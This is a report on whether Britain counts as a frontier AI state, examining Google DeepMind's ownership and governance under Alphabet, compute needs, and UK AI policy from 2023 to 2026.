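# The United Kingdom as host of Google DeepMind and its own frontier prospects

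## Background: Google DeepMind, the British state and the terms used

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory headquartered in King's Cross, London. It makes Gemini, one of the world's most capable families of AI models, and in 2025 it had about 6,000 staff in Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Ministers of both main British parties have called Britain an AI superpower in the making, and DeepMind is a large part of their case. It is less clear how much of the laboratory's standing Britain shares. That depends partly on how companies make AI models and supply them to others.

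### Frontier models and what it takes to make one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable in the world at a given date. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is now well behind it. Frontier models can write, reason, program and operate software across many subjects. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, excels at a single task, so it is not a frontier model. Neither is the driving software made by the British company Wayve. A country can therefore be strong in AI without producing a frontier model.

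A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, the developer has the model predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. In later rounds, the developer gives the model tasks and reinforces whatever worked. The finished weights form a file small enough to copy onto a few storage drives. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

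Training and inference both use computing power, or compute. Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, it takes. Frontier models in 2024 took 10,000 times as much compute to train as those of 2019, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at ministers' request. Clifford expected a similar rise by 2029, which works out at a little over sixfold a year. He assumed slower, fourfold annual growth when planning Britain's public computers, which compounds to about 1,000 over five years. At either rate, staying at the frontier requires repeated investment, because a computer just big enough for a frontier training run in one year would supply, over the same running time, only between a sixteenth and a fortieth of the compute needed for such a run two years later.

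Compute means tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. In Britain, getting that electricity is difficult. When Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched Clifford's plan, he promised data-centre builders faster grid connections and conceded that connections were hard to get. Funding is another obstacle. Clifford thought the existing frontier companies were so far ahead that private investors alone would not fund a new challenger for at least two or three years.

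The remaining ingredient is researchers. Britain has plenty, but they can leave. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) lists the people Google had recently lost: Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI; John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic; and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to a new company called Discovery Loop. Even some of the most sought-after researchers in the field could not take the computers they needed with them. Dean's company will get its cloud computing from Alphabet, which is also a founding investor.

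### Training a model, holding it and renting it

Most users of a frontier model, including governments, access it through the developer's own service. The model runs in a data centre that the developer owns or rents, and the user never has the weights. The developer can raise the price, replace the model, refuse some kinds of request or close the account, and its home government may be able to order it to do any of these.

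Whoever holds a model's weights is much better placed. With enough chips and power for inference, the holder can run the model on its own machines, adapt it, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Models whose weights are published for anyone to download are called open-weight models. Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff that Gemma models had been downloaded more than 900 million times by August 2026.

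Model weights also become outdated. At the growth rates above, a state that has a copy of today's best model but cannot train another has a useful model for a year or two and a second-rate one after that. Only those who can train models can make the successor, and they decide when to start training it, what to train it for and whether to release it.

Clifford divided the compute Britain would need into three kinds, according to who controls it. "Sovereign" compute is owned or allocated by the public sector. "Domestic" compute is in Britain but privately owned and operated. "International" compute is abroad and available to British users through agreements with friendly countries. Clifford expected that the sovereign share would almost certainly be the smallest. An American company's data centre in Britain that holds the company's model weights counts as domestic. It brings jobs and tax revenue,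 and may bring some legal leverage, but British officials cannot simply direct its use.

### DeepMind from 2010 to 2026

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, then an unusual aim. They began with systems that taught themselves to play video games. Google bought the company in 2014, and two years later its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), credits the match with spurring Chinese investment in advanced AI. DeepMind's later program AlphaFold earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. In April 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an American research group. The Next Web reported that the two had developed a rivalry. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023)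 told staff that the merger would combine their talent with the computing power and resources needed for the next generation of AI. The combined unit announced Gemini that December and released the first Gemini 4 models in November 2026.

In August 2026 Hassabis handed daily operations of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind veteran of 13 years, and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would oversee the development of Gemini as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, while Hassabis would advise from the laboratory's new London offices. When Google had earlier made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect, Reuters reported that he would move from London to California for the job.

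### British AI policy since 2023

Before 2023, British governments asked existing regulators to deal with the uses of AI, each in its own sector, and did not regulate its development. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made this approach seem inadequate. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and, within it, an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

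In November of that year Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI and the need for governments to work together on them (UK government, 2023). Getting the United States and China to sign the same text was a diplomatic success, though neither gave up much by signing, since the declaration imposed no obligations. Ritchie and colleagues still judge Britain's international leverage to be limited, because it lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

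Labour won the 2024 election on a platform that included new rules for the most powerful AI models. A year later it had yet to introduce them and had shifted its emphasis to growth. In January 2025 Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, asked whether Britain would be an "AI maker or AI taker" and accepted all fifty of Clifford's recommendations. They included a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030, "AI Growth Zones" with faster planning approval and power for data centres, and a unit called UK Sovereign AI to invest in promising companies. Sovereign AI broadly means AI that a state can keep using on its own terms, though accounts differ on how much of it must be owned domestically. Later that year, American technology companies pledged large investments in Britain.

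The plan's best-remembered slogan, "AI maker, not an AI taker", is vague. Clifford used it to mean both that Britain should be the best state partner for anyone building frontier AI and that it should have "true national champions" of its own. A country could achieve the first entirely with foreign companies. DeepMind's place in the plan is also unclear. Clifford counted it among Britain's "local AI winners", yet the final recommendation, for the Sovereign AI unit, assumes that Britain still needs companies at the frontier to serve as its champions, a need that would be much less pressing if DeepMind already were one.

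Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, sets out where DSIT's responsibilities went. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, joined the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham set up alongside the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department.

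Burnham also promoted Kanishka Narayan, until then the junior minister for AI. *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, dates the appointment to 20 July. Narayan is "cabinet-level" in that he attends cabinet, but he does not have the rank of a full cabinet minister, according to Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026).

The government argued for the change on the grounds that technology runs through the whole economy and should not be handled in isolation. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, calls the change a mistake. DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up, and the AI minister, who used to have the support of one department, now has responsibilities split between two. Ball doubts that Narayan will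 oversee much of AI policy day to day. These judgements date from the first days of the new structure, and AISI at least has moved closer to the prime minister.

In a smaller transfer that matters for DeepMind and similar companies, the Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers for national security risks, moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department just as AISI was arriving at the Cabinet Office. The officials who test frontier models and those who advise on whether to block a sale still work in separate departments, as they did before July. PoliticsHome reported in October that Narayan wanted the government to steer between "boomerism" and "doomerism" in its AI policy (*There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

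### The leading developers in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models now publicly available. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google is based in Mountain View, California. Google DeepMind develops Google's models in London and at its other offices. Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI in Beijing and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, make the best open-weight models, which are somewhat less capable.

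Google's place in the leading group looked uncertain for part of the year. In August, *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late while OpenAI and Anthropic advanced the state of the art. Gemini 4 has since restored the company's position. Whatever status Britain draws from DeepMind depends on how well one company does and on what Alphabet decides about it.

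OpenAI and Anthropic also have sizeable London offices, so British residents work for all three leading laboratories, none of which has a British owner. In this report, a frontier state is one that counts as a producer of frontier models. Britain's claim to be one rests almost entirely on Google DeepMind, which it hosts but does not own. Whether hosting the laboratory makes Britain a frontier state in its own right affects how far it can rely on having the best models in a crisis, and whether other governments would need its consent to an agreement to slow AI down.

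## Four answers to whether Britain is a frontier state

People who debate Britain's standing in AI mostly agree that it hosts Google DeepMind but does not own it. They disagree about which of these facts matters more, and few say what a state must have, or be able to do, to count as a frontier state.

### Four tests and an invented case

At least four tests are in use, usually without a name:

- The location test: a state passes if frontier research or training takes place on its territory.
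- The ownership test: a state passes if a frontier developer has its headquarters there and no foreign owner.
- The control test: a state passes if its government can start, stop or redirect frontier training and release.
- The capacity test: a state passes if it could train a frontier model with people, chips, power and money under its own control.

A laboratory can be in country A, belong to a company in country B, and train its models in data centres in country C.

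| Test | A (laboratory) | B (owner) | C (data centres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Passes: research happens there | Fails | Passes: training happens there |
| Ownership | Fails: the owner is foreign | Passes, if the parent company counts as the developer | Fails |
| Control | Can halt the research in A, and little more | Passes, if its law lets ministers give the parent orders | Can halt a training run in C, and little more |
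| Capacity | Has the researchers, lacks the rest | Has the money, lacks the rest | Has the chips and power, lacks the rest |

Each of the three countries could call itself a frontier state on some definition, but none could make a frontier model alone. Control is also a matter of degree. A's parliament could close the laboratory, but it could not make the company in B release a model or hand over weights stored in C. Closing the laboratory would stop the work only until the company moved it elsewhere.

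Britain is in A's position. How much that matters depends on what the country wants from frontier AI. Location brings salaries, skills and contact with people who know how the models work. The owner gets the profits and appoints the decision-makers. Control matters most in a crisis or when governments try to agree to slow down. If its allies stop selling to it, a state has to rely on its own capacity.

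No country passes a strict version of the capacity test. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that even the United States and China rely on other countries for advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, and on factories in Taiwan. A usable version has to allow some imports, and it makes sense to allow goods more readily than services, because chips already installed in Britain keep working after a dispute with the supplier, while a supplier can cut off a rented model the same day.

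### How one survey classified Britain

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares AI rules in places that host no frontier developer. It counts a jurisdiction as hosting none if no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. The threshold comes from Senate Bill 53, a Californian law on frontier models, and the paper relies on outside estimates of how much compute each model used. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere both train general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold. The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen countries, including Britain, so Britain hosts no frontier developer by this rule.

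That result depends on who counts as the developer of Gemini. If it is Google DeepMind in London, and if Gemini exceeds the compute threshold, Britain is excluded from the sample along with the United States and China. Britain's inclusion in the sample implies that Schwab and colleagues attribute Gemini to Google or Alphabet in California. Their rule refers to headquarters, but for Britain it depends in practice on ownership.

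A rule based on where staff work would instead be too broad. Google DeepMind also has staff in Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland, all of which are in the sample. If those offices contribute to Gemini, these four countries and Britain, a quarter of the twenty jurisdictions, would all count as frontier states, and the term would no longer be of much use for distinguishing between jurisdictions.

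Moving the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, would do little for Britain. Mistral or Cohere might then qualify, which would make France or Canada a frontier host, but Britain would still need a developer that the rule counted as British. A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful over time. At the fourfold annual growth that Clifford assumed for planning, frontier training runs become ten times larger in about 20 months. A company that first crossed 10²⁶ in 2028 would make its home country a frontier host even though its model was far behind the best.

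Schwab and colleagues made this choice to separate states that can regulate at the point where a developer sets a model's capabilities from states that must govern models made elsewhere, by companies they "cannot license or tax". The second description fits Kenya or Chile better than Britain. Parliament can tax a company with offices in London and could make it apply for a licence. Whether a British licence would affect a training run abroad is much less certain.

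### Britain is already at the frontier

The most hopeful answer, based on the location test, is that Britain is at the frontier because researchers in London help to build Gemini, a frontier model. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said in November 2023 that Britain was "among the top three nations in the world for AI". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, quotes her in *A Lost Decade?*, an early 2024 essay on British AI policy, as an example of a claim ministers often made.

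Hassabis credited Britain's universities and talent pool with putting the country at the cutting edge, according to Sandle's March 2025 Reuters report, *UK must have global ambition in AI, DeepMind's Hassabis says*. He added that it mattered to be "at the forefront of these technologies as a country", partly so that Britain could influence how the rest of the world uses them.

Ministers have since described DeepMind more carefully. When the government and the laboratory signed a partnership in December 2025, the government's press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth as Google DeepMind backs UK*, correctly called the company "British-founded" but did not mention who owns it. Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, praised "a firm with roots on both sides of the Atlantic" as an example of collaboration between Britain and the United States. Six months later, *Liz Kendall's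 speech to London Tech Week* listed DeepMind with Anthropic and OpenAI among companies "expanding or opening offices here", a list that would not include a company seen as a national champion.

The partnership also treats DeepMind as an outside supplier. British scientists get priority access to some of DeepMind's research tools, including AlphaGenome, a model for studying DNA. DeepMind promised to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026 and to do more research with AISI. This help is useful, but the government had to ask for it because it cannot direct the company. The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and commits neither side to spending anything.

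The claim that Britain is already at the frontier depends on three premises. The first is that skilled people matter more to frontier AI than computing hardware or company ownership. The second is that enough of the essential people work in London that Gemini would be worse without them. The third is that Britain gains something from their presence that it could not get by buying a Gemini subscription.

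The last premise has some support. People who learn their trade at a leading laboratory go on to found companies, often near where they live. Kendall cited Ineffable, the London company of former DeepMind researcher David Silver, which had just raised $1.1 billion. AI Now, citing the Financial Times of March 2023, puts Britain's share of citations among the hundred leading recent AI papers at 7.2 per cent with DeepMind and 1.9 per cent without it, so one company accounted for nearly three-quarters of Britain's share. This is good evidence that the talent was in Britain, and an equally good reason to worry about how easily the country could lose its position. The reported move to California of Kavukcuoglu, who now oversees Gemini, adds to that worry.

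### Britain hosts a frontier it does not command

Woodward and Rogoyski, who work on cyber security and AI at the University of Surrey, write that Britain "hosts no frontier laboratory". This is literally wrong, since Britain hosts DeepMind, but they mean that Alphabet's ownership makes DeepMind's best models "American products". They divide the world into producer states (the United States and China) and dependent states (everyone else, to varying degrees), and use Britain as an example of a capable but dependent state.

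Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on chokepoints. A state at the hub of a network that other countries need, such as the system banks use to send payment messages, can cut them off. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI works the same way because a handful of companies control access to it. The governments with authority over those companies can therefore decide who uses it. In June 2026 Washington used that authority over two Anthropic models, and British users lost access along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier". On this account, having researchers in London does not help, because Washington would send its order to the parent company.

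They cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, which found that all fifty top-ranked AI models came from the United States or China. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if Gemini is among the fifty, the index must have counted it as American. The figure would then only apply the ownership test, without giving any independent reason to adopt it. The June episode is better evidence, but it concerned a San Francisco company, so it does not settle what would happen if Washington gave a similar order about a model partly developed in London and a British government objected.

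Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, a newsletter written after the cut-off, puts the case more starkly. It says every point of control over the frontier AI that British organisations depend on is outside Britain: the models, the decision about who may use them, and the physical capacity they run on. This is too sweeping for DeepMind, because some of its staff and research are within reach of British law, but it describes an ordinary British customer's position fairly well.

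AI Now reaches a similar judgement from history. The government made no formal statement when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Parliament discussed the company once that year, in a House of Lords debate on research spending several months after the sale. DeepMind only later became a symbol of British prowess in AI and also, in AI Now's words, of failure to compete "without US patronage". AI Now traces the failure to low investment, particularly in computing. DeepMind gave access to compute as one reason for selling to Google, and other British companies depended on American venture capital from the start.

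AI Now disagrees with the Surrey authors about what to do about this. It thinks the wish to rank third in an "AI arms race" led British policy "down a blind alley". In its view, ministers judged success by frontier research and never worked out what a domestic AI industry should do for the rest of the economy. If that is right, Britain could pass all four tests and be little better off.

The view that Britain hosts frontier AI development without controlling it rests on two premises. The first is that control follows ownership, so Alphabet and the American government decide what happens to Gemini. That seems a safe assumption in ordinary times. The second is that any legal power Britain has over the London laboratory is too weak to change those decisions. Whether that is true depends on particular statutes and on how Alphabet would react if a minister used one.

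### Britain should build a frontier developer of its own

If foreign ownership is the weakness, the obvious remedy is a British owner. Calls for one grew louder after the American order of 12 June 2026. Startup Coalition, which lobbies for British start-ups, published *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs* straight afterwards. Jennifer Holly, an Oxford student writing for the website ConservativeHome, complained that Britain was a respected "surveyor" of AI but "owns none of it". Holly expected AISI, which had helped to test one of the withdrawn models, to lose access to it. Holly concluded that "the only solution is to build domestic AI power", with a lot of capital, cheaper energy and faster planning decisions.

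The government had already been moving some way in this direction. In a speech three days before the cut-off, Kendall promised a decisive shift towards backing British AI companies, including those with new approaches to foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. She wanted Britain to be "building the best as well as using the best". But she did not promise a British rival to Gemini, and the £500 million Sovereign AI fund applies no strict ownership test. One of its first investments was in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery business that Alphabet set up.

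Another company in the programme, Cosine, comes closer to what Holly wants. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, describes Lumen Sovereign, a coding model that Cosine was training for release in late 2026 with advice from British banks, defence companies and BT. Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, argues that businesses are beginning to recognise the danger of relying entirely on foreign providers. Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs the Isambard-AI supercomputer and is enthusiastic about what British machines can do, calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier coding model. But Britain could have several successful companies like Cosine and still fail the ownership test, because a model can be very good at programming, and very useful to a bank that fears losing its American supplier, without ranking among the world's best general-purpose models.

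The case for building a full frontier developer rests on a longer chain of premises:

- British ownership would protect the country from a cut-off, even though the chips would come from abroad.
- Britain could find enough money, electricity and researchers, and keep finding them for each new generation of models.
- The company would stay British once it succeeded.
- A model somewhat behind the frontier, which would be far cheaper, would not be good enough.

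Woodward and Rogoyski reject the second premise. They put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal unit of frontier computing in 2026, at three to five billion dollars, several times the Sovereign AI fund. They expect the cost of training to keep compounding. They write that a determined state can always build last year's model, but they see no state other than the United States and China on a credible path to the frontier. Ineffable's $1.1 billion shows that a London company with a famous founder can raise a large sum, but that sum would not pay for one such cluster.

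DeepMind's history counts against the premise that a successful company would stay British. In a 2018 essay that AI Now discusses, the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the sale to Google, and whether it might still buy the laboratory out. The reported price in 2014 was £400 million, less than the Sovereign AI fund has to spend today. Without Google's computers, however, an independent DeepMind might never have built anything like Gemini. A future champion would face the same choice between staying British and getting enough compute, with much larger sums at stake.

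### Britain needs leverage, not a laboratory

Narayan has argued for a less expensive aim. According to Hazell's account of London Tech Week in June 2026, Narayan, as AI minister, said that Britain could be sovereign without owning every layer of the technology, provided it had enough leverage to make its own choices where security, economic progress and human dignity were at stake. At the same event, Kendall spoke of making Britain "a keystone in the global tech architecture".

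The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, makes the fullest version of the argument. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) defines sovereignty as agency and choice, so a state is sovereign to the extent that it can decide deliberately how its people and institutions use AI. The paper argues that copying frontier-scale capability is "neither feasible nor necessary for most countries", and that countries that fail to use the best available systems will lose more independence than those that fail to build them.

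Song and colleagues set out three postures for governments, which a country can mix across areas such as chips, energy, data and models. It can control a system through ownership, legal authority or exclusive command of its operation. It can steer systems that others own, using regulation, purchasing and standards. Or it can depend on a foreign supplier, which they regard as respectable if the state negotiates the terms. They distinguish "maker dependence", in which the state helps to develop the system or obtains a transfer of technology, from "taker dependence", in which it adopts a finished product that it cannot alter or inspect. Under this scheme, Britain depends on Google for Gemini. The December 2025 memorandum makes that dependence somewhat less passive, but it transfers no control over the model.

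The Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing* summarises a paper arguing that countries such as Britain and Japan should make open-source AI a national priority and leave others to build ChatGPT-style frontier models.

Researchers at Cambridge agree that Britain should be selective, but are more worried about the terms on which it relies on foreign AI. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief produced with the university's Bennett School of Public Policy, recommends asking which parts of the AI industry give Britain a strategic advantage instead of whether to build foundation models. It finds that the government has invested in research and computers while public bodies still buy foreign AI by default. It recommends that the government become an early, reliable customer for British AI companies, use competition law against suppliers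 that lock customers in, and insist that foreign partners share knowledge as well as access. Song and colleagues think managed dependence can be a sound strategy, whereas the Cambridge brief uses the phrase for what Britain may end up with if its sovereignty policy fails.

The brief also compares AI with vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain benefited from having AstraZeneca as a vaccine manufacturer on its soil while other countries restricted exports. AI is different, the brief notes, because a supplier can withdraw it remotely and at once. A state can stop vaccines from leaving a factory on its territory, but a laboratory in London gives Britain no comparable control over a finished model that runs elsewhere.

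In a separate piece, the Bennett School (2025) lists powers that a state gains by controlling the data and infrastructure its AI systems depend on, starting with the authority to audit. AISI tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but hospitals, councils and welfare offices use hundreds of other systems that officials can inspect only if the vendor consents. This kind of sovereignty has little to do with the frontier, and Britain could have it with or without DeepMind.

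Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend something close to this. They class Britain as dependent, and advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, keep copies of open-weight models with enough computers to run them, and maintain the expertise to judge what they use. Holly shares the belief that Britain does not control its frontier AI, but concludes that the country must build rather than negotiate for access.

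Advocates of leverage are often vague about what Britain could bargain with. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends building the national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage. The New Statesman (2026) names two that Britain already has, AISI and membership of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It discusses *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Washington grants access to AI in tiers and Britain's intelligence ties put it in the top tier. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain was "not a bystander", because AISI had been one of a handful of organisations to examine Anthropic's new models before release. The American order, issued four days earlier, had made no exception for Britain.

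Privileges of that kind show that Britain is a valued partner. They amount to leverage only if the Americans would miss what Britain provides and Britain could credibly withhold it. Alphabet would miss DeepMind's London researchers, but Britain probably could not credibly withhold them, because threatening to obstruct their work would give the company a reason to move it abroad. AISI may be the better bargaining chip, since the state owns it. Narayan (2026), who had by then joined the cabinet table, relied heavily on AISI in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising that it would help shape international technical standards as Britain prepares to chair the G20 in 2027. In the Tony Blair Institute's terms, setting standards is steering, and Song and colleagues warn that steering becomes symbolic when a state can neither enforce rules nor influence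 demand.

The leverage view therefore assumes that Britain supplies something others cannot easily replace and can withhold it without unacceptable harm to itself. It also assumes that the access Britain wins in return will survive a crisis, and that models a step behind the frontier will be good enough if access fails for a while.

### The facts that would decide between them

Some of this disagreement is about words and would disappear if everyone named their test. The rest depends on facts.

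One question is how much Gemini's development depends on London. If Alphabet could move the essential work to California within a year with little loss, Britain keeps its place at the frontier only as long as Alphabet chooses to stay. If it could not, the laboratory gives Britain more influence than the ownership test suggests. A related question is whether a British minister could lawfully stop a training run, a release or a transfer of staff and model weights, and whether doing so would achieve anything before the work moved abroad.

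The case for building a British developer depends heavily on how long an American cut-off would last and how far behind the best fallback would be. Losing access for three weeks would be an expensive nuisance if Britain could fall back on an open-weight model a few months behind the leaders. Losing it for a year during a period of fast progress would make the case much stronger. Whether Britain could build a developer is a separate question, which depends on how much computing power is actually in the country, who controls it, and whether a British company could raise billions of pounds without selling itself to those providing the money.

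The case for bargaining depends on what the American government and laboratories would lose if Britain stopped co-operating. They would lose something they need if AISI finds dangers that the companies miss and the companies change their models as a result. But if they could get the same tests done elsewhere, Britain's access depends on goodwill.

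## Who controls Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, not a separate company. The founders' original company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still files annual accounts with Companies House, the British company register. British ministers and courts have the most power over Google DeepMind through this company, so its assets and its directors' decisions matter.

### The company in London

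DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 record a single share with a face value of a hundredth of a penny. A British holding company owns that share, and Alphabet owns the holding company through Google LLC, Google's main American company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes between them, so the two of them could ultimately decide the laboratory's future.

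The board has two members, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Hassabis was not on it even when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. The directors leave operating decisions to managers, who keep Alphabet's board informed, and the share's owner can replace both directors at any time. A minister would therefore achieve nothing by negotiating with them over Gemini.

All of the company's revenue comes from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research at cost plus a margin. They paid £1,325 million in 2024, down from £1,527 million in 2023. Google LLC has promised in writing to keep the company solvent, but only for twelve months at a time. The company's revenue is large for a British research body but small compared with Google's spending. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that Google planned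 to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026. That is more than a hundred times the London company's 2024 revenue.

Hardly any of that equipment belongs to the London company. Its tangible assets were worth £176,000 at the end of 2024, all of it in furniture, because it had written down its few computers to nothing. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, including heating. That is an average of about 0.84 megawatts, while a cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs more than 100 megawatts. The company also doesn't rent machines on any scale from outsiders. DeepMind Technologies (2026) reported paying suppliers about £15 million in the first half of the year.

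Staff and related costs made up £1,012 million of the London company's £1,114 million of expenses in 2024. Other Alphabet companies employ the staff and charge the London company for their work.

### Chips, training sites, weights and release

| Layer | Who holds it | Where | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Alphabet, through Google LLC and a British holding company | United States | Little of importance |
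| Board | Two directors, whom the shareholder can replace | A British company under an American parent | What instructions Alphabet gives them |
| Budget | Alphabet and Google LLC | United States | The budget of Google DeepMind as a whole |
| Chips | Google, which designs its own | Made mostly in Taiwan, installed in Google's data centres | How many Google sets aside for Gemini |
| Training clusters | Google | Several data centres, probably most of them American | Which sites trained the current models |
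| Weights | Google | Wherever Google stores and runs its models | Where the master copies are and who can open them |
| Release | Google's senior managers | Mainly California | Who has the final say |

Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself, called tensor processing units. Its technical reports on earlier Gemini models describe training runs spread across several data centres, which they do not name. In 2024 the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis pointed to Google's large campuses in Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio. Google also has a data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, but has not widely publicised any Gemini training there.

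Researchers in London work with Gemini's weights, but they can do so over a network, and Google can cancel their access from California. Some copies of weights have probably been in Britain, though. In 2025 Google Cloud offered British customers a version of Gemini Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, that processed their data entirely within the country, which requires running the model there. Anyone who seized the machines would still have to get past Google's encryption, and would get only a second-tier model that was already ageing.

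The release decision has moved furthest from London. Besides Gemini's development, Kavukcuoglu now runs the teams behind the Gemini app and those that serve outside developers, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Kavukcuoglu, who is now in California, therefore oversees both building the model and releasing it to customers. Google also decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in September and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

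### From the 2014 sale to the 2026 reshuffle

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control over their technology when Google bought the company in January 2014. Google did not disclose the price, and press reports ranged from $400 million to £400 million (then about $650 million). Google agreed to create an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology, and to rule out military and surveillance uses. Hassabis insisted that the company stay in London. *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, described a further document in 2019, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would have put the ethics board in charge of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

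The British government was not a party to any of this. Google never published the ethics board's membership. The promises were also structurally weak because, once Google owned DeepMind, it was on both sides of any agreement between them.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a structure used by non-profits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's ethics. By then Google had covered DeepMind's losses for years and supplied its computers, and the founders had no other comparable backer.

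The promise about military use no longer holds either. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology. Axios reported that several employees said publicly they had resigned over the agreement, but it went ahead.

The 2023 merger with Google Brain made it much harder to separate DeepMind from Google. *Google DeepMind*, a joint note to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, announced that Hassabis would be in charge of Google's most capable general AI systems. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research from California, became chief scientist and reported directly to Pichai. Dean's first task was to lead a project to build "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini. Before the merger, a buyer or a government that detached DeepMind from Google would have had a complete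 laboratory except for the computers. Afterwards it would have had only part of the team building Gemini, which was spread across two continents. DeepMind Technologies nevertheless told Companies House that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company".

For a while the merger strengthened London. Hassabis demanded and got more control after Google's image generator failed embarrassingly in 2024, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). That October, Pichai announced in Google's *The AI opportunity* that the Gemini app team would join DeepMind under Hassabis. But Bloomberg's sources said that having researchers on separate continents slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places. From June 2025 Kavukcuoglu answered to Pichai as Google's chief AI architect and to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer.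 Since August 2026 he has answered to Pichai alone. Constantin gives two explanations for Hassabis's withdrawal. Google's is that he preferred science to management and had been handing over Gemini for a year; the other puts more weight on a struggle over control. Either way, the most important decisions about Gemini moved from London to California without a sale or transfer of shares, and Google needed no one's permission in Britain.

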